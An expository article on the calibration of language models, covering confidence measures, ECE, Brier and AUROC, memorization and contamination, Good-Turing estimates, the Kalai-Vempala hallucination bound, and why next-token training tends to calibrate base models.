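# Memorization, Generalization and the Calibration of Language Models on Unfamiliar Questions

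## Calibration, memorization and the question that joins them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Developers first train a neural network to do only this on a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. Post-training, often with reinforcement learning, then turns the base model into an assistant or a reasoning model. The network outputs probabilities at every stage, and researchers can check them against how often the model is right on questions with known answers.

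A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large base models were close to calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions, provided the prompt listed the options by letter. This result could have two explanations. The training text may have contained the same questions or similar ones, and the model's probabilities may reflect that text. Or the model may compute something that tracks its own chance of error, which would work just as well on new questions.

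Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. Anyone who reads a model's 70% as a credence will want to use it on questions whose answers are still unknown, where a number carried over from old text is least useful. Keeling and Street (2024) warn in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that even if language models have credences, the techniques for measuring them may not track the truth. Good calibration on questions from the training text would do little to settle that doubt.

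### Where a confidence number comes from

Here, "confidence" means any number treated as the model's probability of being right. There are four common ways to get one.

Token probabilities are the most direct measure of a model's confidence. For a question with options A to D, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, read the probabilities of the four letters at the point where the answer should appear, rescale them to sum to one, and take the largest. Raw values of 0.56, 0.16, 0.04 and 0.04 become 0.7, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, so the confidence is 0.7. Confidence in a free-text answer is harder to measure. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which penalizes long answers, so researchers often correct for length by taking the $T$-th root for an answer of $T$ tokens. This correction doesn't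 account for different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", between which the model divides its probability. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, describe the usual remedy, which is to group answers by meaning before measuring confidence.

Repeated sampling needs no access to the probabilities. The researcher puts the same question to the model several times (Terranova and colleagues use ten) and takes the share of the most common answer: seven out of ten gives 0.7. The number is coarse, and as *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, its precision depends on how many samples one draws. It is also, strictly, a measure of output consistency, meaning how strongly the model's answers to one question concentrate on a single option. Yax, Palminteri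 and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, compute output consistency exactly from the option probabilities $p_k$:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Here $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy, a measure of spread. The score is 0 when all options are equally probable and 1 when one option has all the probability. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that picks the same wrong option every time scores 1.

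A verbal statement is the percentage that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. This method works with any model, including commercial ones whose developers withhold token probabilities, but the percentage is generated text and follows patterns common in text. Terranova and colleagues found that stated percentages favour multiples of five, and that verbal confidence sometimes falls below 25% on questions with four options, even though a blind guess would be right 25% of the time. Calibration also shifts with the wording of the prompt, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026).

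The last source is a probe, a small classifier that estimates a quantity such as likely correctness from the network's activations, the numbers its layers produce while processing a text. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of activations and uses a fixed function to map it to the range from 0 to 1. To train a probe, a researcher collects activations for thousands of answers, labels each answer right or wrong, and fits the classifier without changing the network. The probe therefore has its own training set, separate from the model's.

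These numbers do not agree. Terranova and colleagues compared 23 models of up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities had the best calibration, followed by repeated sampling and then stated percentages. In a smaller check on free-text answers, verbal hedges such as "probably", rather than token probabilities, had the best calibration. Post-training tended to worsen the calibration of token probabilities and sampling but improve that of verbal confidence. Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on which source of confidence is measured.

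### Measuring the match

Calibration belongs to a set of answers, since a single answer is only right or wrong. The commonest summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, set out together with its faults. Sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups of similar confidence. In each group $m$, with $n_m$ answers, take the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence, then average the gaps, weighted by group size:

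$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(m) - \mathrm{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

Take ten answers, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6. If four of the first five are right and three of the second, the gaps are $|0.8-0.9| = 0.1$ and $|0.6-0.6| = 0$, and the ECE is 0.05. Now keep the confidences and suppose that only two in each group are right. The gaps become 0.5 and 0.2, and the ECE is 0.35. (Ten answers are far too few for a real test. One more error in a group of five moves its accuracy by twenty points.)

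The Brier score skips the grouping. It is the mean squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and the ten answers score 0.205 in the good case and 0.385 in the bad one. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Calibration is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.005 in the good case. Resolution, which the formula subtracts, is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy of 70%, here 0.01. Uncertainty reflects the difficulty of the set and is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. The score is therefore $0.005 - 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205$. In the bad case both groups are 40% right, so resolution is zero and the distinction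 between 0.9 and 0.6 carries no information about which answers are right.

Researchers often want only that last property, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Rescaling the confidences doesn't change AUROC as long as their order stays the same. If a model gives 0.9 confidence to five answers that are all right and 0.8 to five that are all wrong, its AUROC is 1, but its ECE is 0.45, mainly because it gave 80% confidence to five wrong answers. Conversely, a model that gives every answer 0.7 confidence and is right 70% of the time has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

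One weakness of ECE is that its value depends on how answers are grouped. Putting the same ten answers into one wide group lowers it from 0.45 to 0.35, because overconfidence in one of the original groups cancels underconfidence in another. ECE values from studies that group answers differently are therefore only loosely comparable.

Ranking and calibration can differ in practice. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) compared a forecasting model's stated probabilities with a probe on its activations. The AUROC values were nearly identical, at 0.756 and 0.758, but the ECE was 0.093 for the stated probabilities and 0.044 for the probe. Forecasts the model stated at 0.93 came true 70% of the time.

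None of these measures gives the direction of the error, so Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy. Across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. Overconfidence depended heavily on difficulty. When the task was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. On easy question sets, most models were underconfident. This pattern complicates everything that follows, because unfamiliar questions are often also hard. A model whose confidence hardly varies will look overconfident on any hard set, whether or not its training text covered the subject.

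### Memorization, contamination and shift

Memorization means that a model's output depends on having seen a particular item in training, so removing the item and retraining the model would change the output. Formal measures of this exist, and they matter most for the frequency of facts. *FictionalQA* (2025) separates verbatim memorization, where the model can reproduce a training passage exactly, from factual memorization, where it reproduces the content in other words. *Memory Dial* (2026) cites a looser account, a spectrum from exact recall to the reuse of general patterns. Memorization is not bad in itself, since a model cannot work out the year a bridge opened by reasoning and has to get it from somewhere. The separate question here is whether the model's confidence in that year also depends on having seen the particular item.

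Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in the training data. It spoils benchmarks, the fixed question sets developers use to compare models, because a score meant to measure ability then partly measures recall. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, sort training leaks by what the text contains: the test item, the document from which someone wrote the item, the later event that settled its answer, or the general pattern of such items. Keeping a test private stops only leaks of the item itself, so a newly written question about an old medical case report can still have its answer in the training text. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) uses the term more broadly, to include training on other questions from the same source as the test, though many people would call that practice.

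To test what remains when a model can't rely on a stored item, an experimenter needs a distribution shift, which is a difference between the training data and the test data. Four kinds of shift recur, and each removes something different.

A test can ask about a new topic. Yax and colleagues, for instance, divide their questions by category, so that a confidence estimator trained on some sciences is tested on philosophy or ophthalmology. A test can also keep a familiar task but change its rules, which researchers call a counterfactual task. In base 9, 15 + 26 is 42, while nearly every text that contains the sum gives 41. Other tests ask about events after the end of the training data, so that no training text can contain the outcome. Still others change the names, numbers or phrasing of a question but not the reasoning it requires. Angulo and colleagues cite models that score well on newly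 written word problems but often fail when someone renames the people or adds an irrelevant clause.

A test can be new in one respect and familiar in others. No one yet knows whether a central bank will raise rates next March, but the question's topic, its wording and the usual answer to earlier versions are all familiar. Novelty also depends on whether the comparison is with the probe's training data or the model's. Arithmetic is a distant task for a probe trained on trivia, even if the underlying model was trained on many sums.

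### Three hypotheses

Suppose test questions come in three kinds. Seen questions appeared in the training text, perhaps in paraphrase. Similar questions did not, but closely related questions did. For distant questions, neither the question nor a closely related one appeared. Three hypotheses about where a model's probabilities come from make different predictions about its calibration on each kind.

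| Hypothesis | Seen | Similar | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored association | good, if the records are reliable | fails | fails, about equally |
| Similarity-based association | good | declines with distance | poor |
| General uncertainty signal | good | good | good, with confidence falling as accuracy falls |

Under the stored-association hypothesis, the model retrieves each probability from a record of the particular item. If seven training documents date a bridge to 1932 and three date it to 1933, the model assigns 0.7 to 1932. Over many such facts, the model is calibrated as long as the majority version is right about as often as its share of the documents suggests. When the model has no record of an item, it still produces a probability, but that probability is unrelated to correctness, however close the question is to the training text.

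Similarity-based association is a looser version of this, in which the model carries a probability over from similar training items, and the result becomes less reliable as the similarity decreases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) mentions a related idea, the "approximate retrieval" view, that some outputs are blends of similar training documents. The paper's experiments suggest that similar questions should be treated as a separate category. Training on rewritten versions of half of a reasoning benchmark raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves, but accuracy on a related benchmark barely changed. The related benchmark was a weak control because the model scored near chance on it before the training, and the experiment measured accuracy, not confidence.

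A general uncertainty signal would be a single internal quantity that predicts correctness on new topics and tasks as well as familiar ones. A model could have such a signal and still do badly on distant questions, as long as its confidence fell along with its accuracy, so a fall in accuracy alone does not count against any of the three hypotheses. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a useful standard for such a signal. He contrasts memorization and table look-up with processing that runs on internal representations, and requires a representation both to carry information about a feature and to play a causal role in behaviour. A probe that predicts correctness from the activations shows only that they carry the information.

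The signal might preserve the order of answers on new tasks but lose their scale, so that AUROC held steady while ECE rose. Kadavath and colleagues saw roughly this when they trained a model on trivia to predict whether it could answer a question. On arithmetic, code and story completion, the predictions still separated many answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but they were poorly calibrated. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), even the ranking carried over only to some tasks. A probe trained on trivia ranked answers usefully on other factual sets but stayed near chance on school mathematics problems.

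Questions with changed rules should best separate the hypotheses, because the nearest stored answer is wrong. If confidence comes from similar items, a model asked for 15 + 26 in base 9 should be highly confident in 41, the base-10 answer. A general signal should reflect the problem and lower that confidence. New topics separate the hypotheses less clearly, since a decline there could result from distance from the training data or from difficulty, and distinguishing the two requires a comparison at equal accuracy.

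The answer can differ between questions, even within one model. Yax and colleagues trained ten models to predict their own accuracy. The resulting confidence followed actual accuracy on questions close to the training set, but followed output consistency on distant ones. Output consistency is available for any question, but it does not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

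## Word-counting models as calibrated lookup tables

The purest case of stored association is a table of counts. A program reads the training text and records how often each word followed each context, where a context is the last word or the last few words. The result is an n-gram model. A bigram model uses one word of context and a trigram model uses two. The model's probability for a word $w$ after a context $h$ is a ratio of two counts, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, write as

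$$P(w \mid h) = \frac{C(h\,w)}{C(h)}$$

where $C(h)$ is the number of times the context occurred and $C(h\,w)$ the number of times $w$ came next. In their example, a collection of questions put to a restaurant guide, "want" occurs 927 times and "to" follows it 608 times, so the model gives "to" a probability of 0.66.

Such a table can be well calibrated. If a context occurred 1,000 times in the training text and word A came next 700 times, the table gives A a probability of 0.7. In fresh text from the same source, A will again follow the context about 70% of the time, since the standard error of an estimate from 1,000 observations is only about 1.5 percentage points. The same is true of other frequent contexts, so about 70% of the predictions the table makes at 0.7 come true. In text from another source, A might follow the context only 40% of the time. The table would still give 0.7, which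 is 0.3 too high, because it has no way to detect that the source has changed.

Durrett and Klein (2011), in *An Empirical Investigation of Discounting in Cross-Domain Language Models*, measured this effect on news text. They randomly split *New York Times* articles from 1995 into two halves of about 50 million words each. Three-word sequences that occurred ten times in the first half occurred 8.5 times on average in the second, with a median of 8. In an equally large sample of 1995 articles from the news agency Agence France-Presse, the average was 6.04 and the median was 1, and almost 40% of the sequences never appeared. Even a change of year within the *New York Times* made the counts less reliable. The experiment compared counts, not probabilities. The gap between the average of 6.04 and the median of 1 means that the counts did not shrink together, as they would need to for some of the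 error to cancel in a ratio of counts.

### A discount for novelty

The table is poorly calibrated on rare contexts even when the source stays the same. If a context occurred only once, the table gives the word that followed it a probability of 1.0 and every other word zero. Over many such contexts, the same word will follow again only some of the time, so the table is most overconfident where it has the least data. The remedy, known as smoothing or discounting, is to move some probability from the words recorded after a context to words that were not.

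The size of the discount matters because too large a discount can ruin a sound estimate. The simplest method adds one to every count, including the zeros. The restaurant questions have a vocabulary of 1,446 words, so this method raises the count of "want to" from 608 to 609 and the count of "want" from 927 to 2,373. The estimated probability of "to" after "want" falls from 0.66 to 0.26.

The Good-Turing estimate gives a better discount. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it during their wartime work on German ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. It estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of everything that a sample does not contain. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (2026) notes that the missing mass is also the probability that the next observation will be something new.

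Take 10,000 observations of facts, in which 2,000 facts occur exactly once. Remove one observation at random and check whether the remaining 9,999 contain the same fact. They lack it only if the removed fact was one of the 2,000, which has a probability of 2,000/10,000, or 20%. If the observations are independent draws from an unchanging source, their order carries no information, so the removed observation can stand in for the next one. About 20% of future observations should therefore be new facts. With $N_1$ for the number of facts seen once and $n$ for the number of observations, the estimate is

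$$\widehat{MF} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

This ratio is the monofact rate. A table with a monofact rate of 20% should reserve a probability of 0.2 for facts it doesn't contain and divide the remaining 0.8 among those it does. The estimate needs a large pool of observations. For a single context seen once, the rate would be 100%, and the table would reserve all its probability for facts it doesn't contain. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, use earlier results to show that, for any source, the estimate lies within $3\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/n}$ of the true missing mass with probability at least $1-\delta$. For 10,000 observations and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 6.3 percentage points.

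The estimate does much better than that on real text. In 1989 Church and Gale, in *Enhanced Good-Turing and Cat.Cal*, tested it on 44 million words from the Associated Press, putting alternate word pairs into two halves. The first half contained 2,053,146 pairs that occurred exactly once, so the estimate predicts about that many occurrences of new pairs in the second half. There were 2,046,125, a difference of 0.3%. The method also corrects the counts of pairs already in the table. A pair seen $r$ times should count as

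$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{N_{r+1}}{N_r}$$

where $N_r$ is the number of pairs seen $r$ times. For pairs seen once this gives 0.446, and their actual average in the second half was 0.448. An uncorrected table would have predicted 1, more than twice too many. The correction matters less as counts grow: pairs seen eight times recurred 7.22 times on average. Church and Gale chose an unusually favourable split, however. They had found that two half-year periods of the same news service gave quite different samples.

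Good-Turing gives the total probability of new items but not how to divide it among them, and 160 billion possible word pairs were missing from the first half of the text. Church and Gale divided the total according to how common the two words were separately, expecting two common words to appear together more often than two rare ones. This produced about 1,200 distinguishable probabilities for unseen pairs, spread over five orders of magnitude, and they agreed well with the held-out text. A model built only from counts can therefore be calibrated on combinations it has never encountered. This is a simple form of similarity-based association, and it makes good calibration on new items weaker evidence of a general uncertainty signal.

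### Kalai and Vempala's theorem

If a model generates whole statements, the probability it reserves for novelty goes to statements that were not in its training text. Kalai and Vempala proved that, under certain conditions, almost all of that probability goes to false statements. They call plausible false statements hallucinations, a term now common for the errors of language models.

This version of calibration applies to generation, not to answers. Let $p$ be the probability of each statement in the source and $g$ the probability that the model generates it. The model is calibrated if, for every $z$, the statements it generates with probability $z$ have an average probability of $z$ in the source. The miscalibration score groups statements that have the same $g$, replaces each statement's $p$ with its group's average, and takes half the sum of the absolute differences between these averages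 and $g$ over all statements. In practice, each group covers a range of similar probabilities. The score is 0 for a calibrated model and at most 1.

The simplest form of the theorem gives a lower bound on $g(H)$, the probability that a generated statement is false:

$$g(H) \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \mathrm{Mis}(g,p) - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number $s$ measures how rare facts are, with at most $e^{-s}$ facts for every falsehood. Suppose the monofact rate is 20%, there are a million falsehoods for each fact, and $\delta$ is 0.05. With 100 million training documents, the last two terms total less than 0.001, so a perfectly calibrated model must generate falsehoods at least 19.9% of the time. With 10,000 documents, the final term is 0.054, and the lower bound falls to 14.6%.

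The proof has two steps. First, about 20% of future statements from the source will be new facts, so a calibrated model has to put roughly 20% of its probability on statements it hasn't seen. Averaging within groups cannot remove much of this, because each unseen statement has only a tiny expected probability. Second, the model cannot distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

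The setting is idealized. Each document contains at most one statement, everything in the documents is true, and they are drawn independently from a source that doesn't change. The model generates text without a prompt. Most of these simplifications make the model's task easier, so real conditions would often raise the error rate. However, Kalai and Vempala say that some features of real text, such as several facts in one document, might lower it.

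The regularity assumption requires that, once the training text is known, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and has the same expected probability in the source. A weaker version of the theorem tolerates limited departures from this. The assumption holds for arbitrary facts, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday and where, because a model can't infer one person's lunch from other people's. It fails for systematic facts such as $17 < 252395$. A model that has learned the rule can tell this inequality from a false one even if nobody has ever written it down, so the second step of the proof no longer works. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) uses the same division between facts that a model must learn from observations and facts that follow from rules. The boundary isn't always clear. For example, Kalai and Vempala exclude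 people who eat the same lunch every day, because their habits are too predictable.

The theorem also does not explain every invented fact. References to books and articles usually appear in several places, because authors and indexes repeat them, so their monofact rate should be low. Kalai and Vempala conclude that invented references, a well-known fault of language models, must have another cause, such as limited model capacity.

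Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that respond to prompts and can answer "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur there exactly once, a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They also point out that a model that only repeats error-free training text is an exception, because it makes no errors. This model is a table of whole facts without the discount for novelty, so it gives zero probability to the new facts that make up 20% of future text. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 0.2, which reduces the lower bound on its errors to zero.

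Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, found that calibration is not essential to the argument. They define innovation as the probability a model gives to statements absent from its training data. When many facts remain unseen, a calibrated model must innovate. But a model that innovates will, with high probability, produce falsehoods whether or not it is calibrated. Giving up calibration reduces false statements only to the extent that it reduces innovation.

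### Calibrated tokens and false facts

Kalai and Vempala remark that trigram models are naturally calibrated at the token level, yet hallucination was never a major problem with them, because they mostly produce gibberish. Token-level calibration means, for example, that about 90% of the words predicted with a probability of 0.9 come next. Calibration over facts applies to whole statements, however the model words them.

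A model can be calibrated without using all the relevant context. Suppose a text consists of film records in the order director, genre, year. Ninety percent of the records read "Adams, drama, 1994" and the other ten percent read "Baker, drama, 2001". After "drama", a bigram model gives 1994 a probability of 0.9 and 2001 a probability of 0.1, which exactly match their frequencies in the text. But the model looks back only one word, so it gives these same probabilities whether the director is Adams or Baker.

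| Statement | Probability in the source | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Adams, drama, 1994 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Adams, drama, 2001 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Baker, drama, 1994 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Baker, drama, 2001 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The model is perfectly calibrated over tokens, but its miscalibration over facts is 0.18, and 18% of the records it generates are false.

Calibration over facts does not guarantee truth either. If the two films were equally common, the model would generate each of the four records with probability 0.25. In the source, the two true records would have probability 0.5 each and the two false ones zero, so the four probabilities would also average 0.25. The model would be perfectly calibrated over facts as well, but half of the records it generated would be false. The monofact rate could be zero in both versions, since each true record may occur thousands of times. The theorem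 gives a lower bound on the error rate, and a model with too little context can be far above it.

### Miao and Kearns's experiments

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, published in final form in February 2026, tested the theory on bigram models of much the same kind. They took film records from the IMDb database, each listing an actor, co-star, film, director, genre and year. To control the monofact rate, they copied each record a random number of times, drawing the number from a Pareto distribution with density

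$$f(x) = \frac{\gamma}{x^{\gamma+1}}, \qquad x \ge 1$$

When $\gamma$ is small, a few records have many copies and dominate the sample. When $\gamma$ is large, the numbers of copies are nearly equal and most records in the sample occur once. Miao and Kearns then drew 10,000 records with replacement, trained a bigram model on them, generated 10,000 new records from the model and counted the false ones.

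As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a slope of one half is consistent with a bound that subtracts miscalibration. Miao and Kearns did not try to turn the bound into an equation because the coefficients varied with the model and the data.

The result supports the predicted relationship but doesn't isolate the mechanism in the proof. Every adjacent pair of items in a generated record also occurs somewhere in the training records, so a false record must combine true ones that share an item in the middle, such as a director or a genre. A sample with few monofacts also tends to contain fewer distinct records, which leaves fewer ways to combine them. This difference could account for some of the rise. Miao and Kearns did find that models with a longer context made fewer false statements,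 while the relationship among the three quantities stayed the same.

They next held the monofact rate fixed and worsened the calibration on purpose. They chose a subset of the 5,000 training records and added one extra count for each word pair in it. Doing this for 312 records, about 6% of the set, halved the share of false output in some cases. Doing it for all the records restored the original model, because the ratios between the counts were unchanged.

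The last experiments used transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Miao and Kearns fine-tuned (trained further) two sizes each of the older models T5 and GPT-2 on sets of 10,000 invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5% to 99.8%. The models again made fewer false statements when the monofact rate was lower. In the smaller T5, at a monofact rate of about 28%, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times in the last third of training cut false statements by roughly 40%. The model's accuracy on questions about particular facts, such as someone's birthday, stayed close to what it was before the repetition. Without the repetition, accuracy kept rising slowly, but false statements remained more common.

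Other settings used 2.5 times the baseline compute and reduced false statements by up to 62%. The method did not work on every model. In both GPT-2 models, whose design is closer to that of most current language models, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8 to 10%. Repetition at both stages didn't help any of the four models. Miao and Kearns suggest that repetition, where it works, concentrates probability on a few well-learned facts, so the model produces uncertain ones less often. In Das and Srivastava's terms, it innovates less. However, the model may produce the repeated facts too often. These results cover only small models and one kind of fact, but they show that a model can become less calibrated and more truthful at the same time.

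### A memorizer that passes the test

Kalai and Vempala also show that their bound can't be much higher in general. Their proof uses an algorithm that is essentially a calibrated lookup table. It stores every fact in the training text and computes the monofact rate. If the rate is 20%, the algorithm outputs a stored fact 80% of the time, with all stored facts equally likely, and a random unseen statement the other 20%. Its miscalibration is no larger than the error of the Good-Turing estimate, so with 10,000 observations it is at most 0.063 with 95% probability. It shrinks as the training text grows. The algorithm's rate of false statements never exceeds the monofact rate.

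This algorithm uses only two probabilities, one for everything it has stored and one for everything else, so a common fact gets the same probability as a rare one, and a likely new statement gets the same probability as an absurd one. Kalai and Vempala compare this undemanding kind of calibration to that of a weather forecaster who gives the annual average chance of rain every day. Those forecasts are calibrated, but they have no resolution because they are the same every day.

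A good calibration score on text from the training source therefore can't show where a model's probabilities come from, because a lookup table can also score well. The philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine similarly passes for a good conversationalist by looking up every reply. Testing on new items from the same source can't show this either, since Church and Gale's word counts were calibrated even on pairs missing from the table.

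## Why next-word training makes base models calibrated

A lookup table is calibrated because its probabilities are recorded frequencies. A neural network keeps no such record, and developers train it to make each next token of the training text more probable, not to be calibrated. Yet the probabilities of base models match their accuracy on many question sets. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain this as a side effect of training. They argue that a gap between confidence and accuracy makes the model's predictions of text worse, so training tends to remove it. They extend this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers.

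### Confidence in a meaning

Nakkiran and colleagues draw 50 answers to each open question and group them by meaning. Usually a second language model helps by reducing each answer to a short standard form and judging which forms are equivalent. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write "Sydney", "It's Sydney" or "The capital is Sydney", which all count as one answer. The largest group counts as the model's answer, and that group's share of the 50 is the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Sydney, the model has a confidence of 0.7 in a wrong answer, since the capital is Canberra.

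In symbols, let $B_x(z)$ be the group to which answer $z$ to question $x$ belongs. The model's probability for a group $k$ is the total probability of all the answers in it:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z\,:\,B_x(z)=k} p(z \mid x)$$

Let $k^*$ be the group with the highest probability and $y$ the reference answer. The model is calibrated over the groups if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$\Pr\bigl[B_x(y) = k^* \;\big|\; \pi_x(k^*) = c\bigr] = c$$

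A model is calibrated if, among questions where its largest group of answers has probability 0.7, that group is right 70% of the time. This definition works for any grouping, even by first letter, and a model can be calibrated over one grouping and not another. It covers only the largest group. Calibration over the full list of probabilities is too much to expect, since an open question can have thousands of possible answers.

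### Why a gap raises the loss

Training a base model means minimizing its log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the text that actually came next. The unit is the nat. Suppose that on all the questions where a model has 70% confidence, it is right only 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers, the expected loss is

$$-0.6\ln 0.7 - 0.4\ln 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

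Lowering the confidence to 0.6 changes this to

$$-0.6\ln 0.6 - 0.4\ln 0.4 \approx 0.673$$

The correction reduces the loss by 0.023 nats per question without requiring the model to learn any new facts. The reduction is the same when there are many possible answers and wordings. The model multiplies the probability of every answer in the largest group by 6/7 and the probability of every other answer by 4/3. The probabilities still sum to 1, and the relative probabilities of the wordings within each group don't change.

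*When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model predicting a yes-or-no outcome is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function applied to its output probabilities would lower its expected loss. This is true of log loss and of any other strictly proper loss, meaning one whose expected value is lowest only when the stated probability is the true one. The condition is much weaker than having the lowest possible loss, so a model can know very little and still satisfy it. Kalai and colleagues argue similarly in their work on hallucination that if rescaling a base model's probabilities would reduce its loss, training has not reached a local minimum.

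But minimizing the loss does not guarantee calibration, because the model may be unable to make the correction. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to data. One class of points is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. In the overlap, from −1 to 1, both classes are equally likely, so the right probability is 0.5. The fitted curve rises steadily across the overlap, so it is miscalibrated even though no other curve of its kind has a lower loss. Fixing it would take a curve that is flat across the overlap, with a step at each end. A deep network can add such a shape with a few extra layers, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained networks to be calibrated.

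As the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy narrows, the benefit of closing it shrinks quickly. For a model with 70% confidence and 69% accuracy, closing the gap would reduce the loss by only about 0.0002 nats, a hundredth of the reduction for a gap ten times as wide. Training should therefore remove large gaps more reliably than small ones.

Calibration on new text requires that no easy correction would lower the loss on new text, but training directly reduces only the loss on the training set. Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) found in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* that neural networks are typically calibrated on their own training data, and that the extra calibration error on test data is no larger than the difference between test error and training error. Older image classifiers were trained repeatedly on small datasets until they fitted them almost perfectly,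 and they were often badly overconfident on new images. Language models train on so much text, often in a single pass, that their loss on new text stays close to their training loss.

### Correcting an answer one token at a time

A language model never outputs its confidence in "Sydney" as a number that it could simply lower. It outputs one token at a time, so it has to spread the correction over the tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the formula. Let $v$ be the model's confidence in its largest group, $\tau(v)$ the size of the correction at that confidence, and $g$ the probability that the answer will end up in the largest group if it continues with a given token. The corrected probability of that token is proportional to

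$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl[\,1 + (e^{\tau(v)} - 1)\,g\,\bigr]$$

Suppose the model begins its answer with "Sydney" 40% of the time, "Canberra" 10% and "It's" 50%, and that answers beginning with "It's" go on to name Sydney 60% of the time. The total probability of Sydney is then $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. Lowering it to 0.6 requires $e^{\tau(v)} \approx 0.643$.

| First word | Original probability | Chance of ending at Sydney ($g$) | Factor | Corrected probability |
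|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.40 | 1 | 0.643 | 0.343 |
| It's | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.786 | 0.524 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.133 |

After "It's", the same formula lowers the probability of "Sydney" from 0.6 to 0.491. The new total is $0.343 + 0.524 \times 0.491 = 0.6$, as intended.

To find the right factor for "It's", the model must estimate how likely it is to name each city before it names one, but it does not need to know that the capital is Canberra. The argument's central condition is that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone. Being usually right is neither necessary nor sufficient for meeting this condition.

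The whole explanation depends on three claims, with different degrees of support.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no correction of this kind would lower its loss | Proof |
| If the model can predict which group its answer will fall into, the correction is easy to learn | Proof that a small addition to the network can represent the correction, but not that training will find it |
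| Pretraining uses up every saving that is easy to learn | Conjecture, with a proof of a weaker statement about slightly larger networks |

Nakkiran and colleagues are open about this, and present the full chain as a conjecture that they test by experiment.

### Tests on base models

They tested Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on four sets of open questions: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (OpenMathInstruct-2), trivia (TriviaQA) and factual questions that earlier OpenAI models found difficult (SimpleQA). Each prompt contained five worked examples and asked for a short answer, a full sentence or, in mathematics only, step-by-step reasoning. This gave more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style.

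Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they gave short answers or sentences. On the harder mathematics, for example, the base version of Qwen3 14B had a calibration error (a smoothed version of ECE) of 0.03 with short answers and 0.02 with sentences. Models below one billion parameters were about as well calibrated as large ones, whereas earlier work on multiple-choice questions found that calibration improved with size. More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones, which fits the argument, since accuracy plays no part in it.

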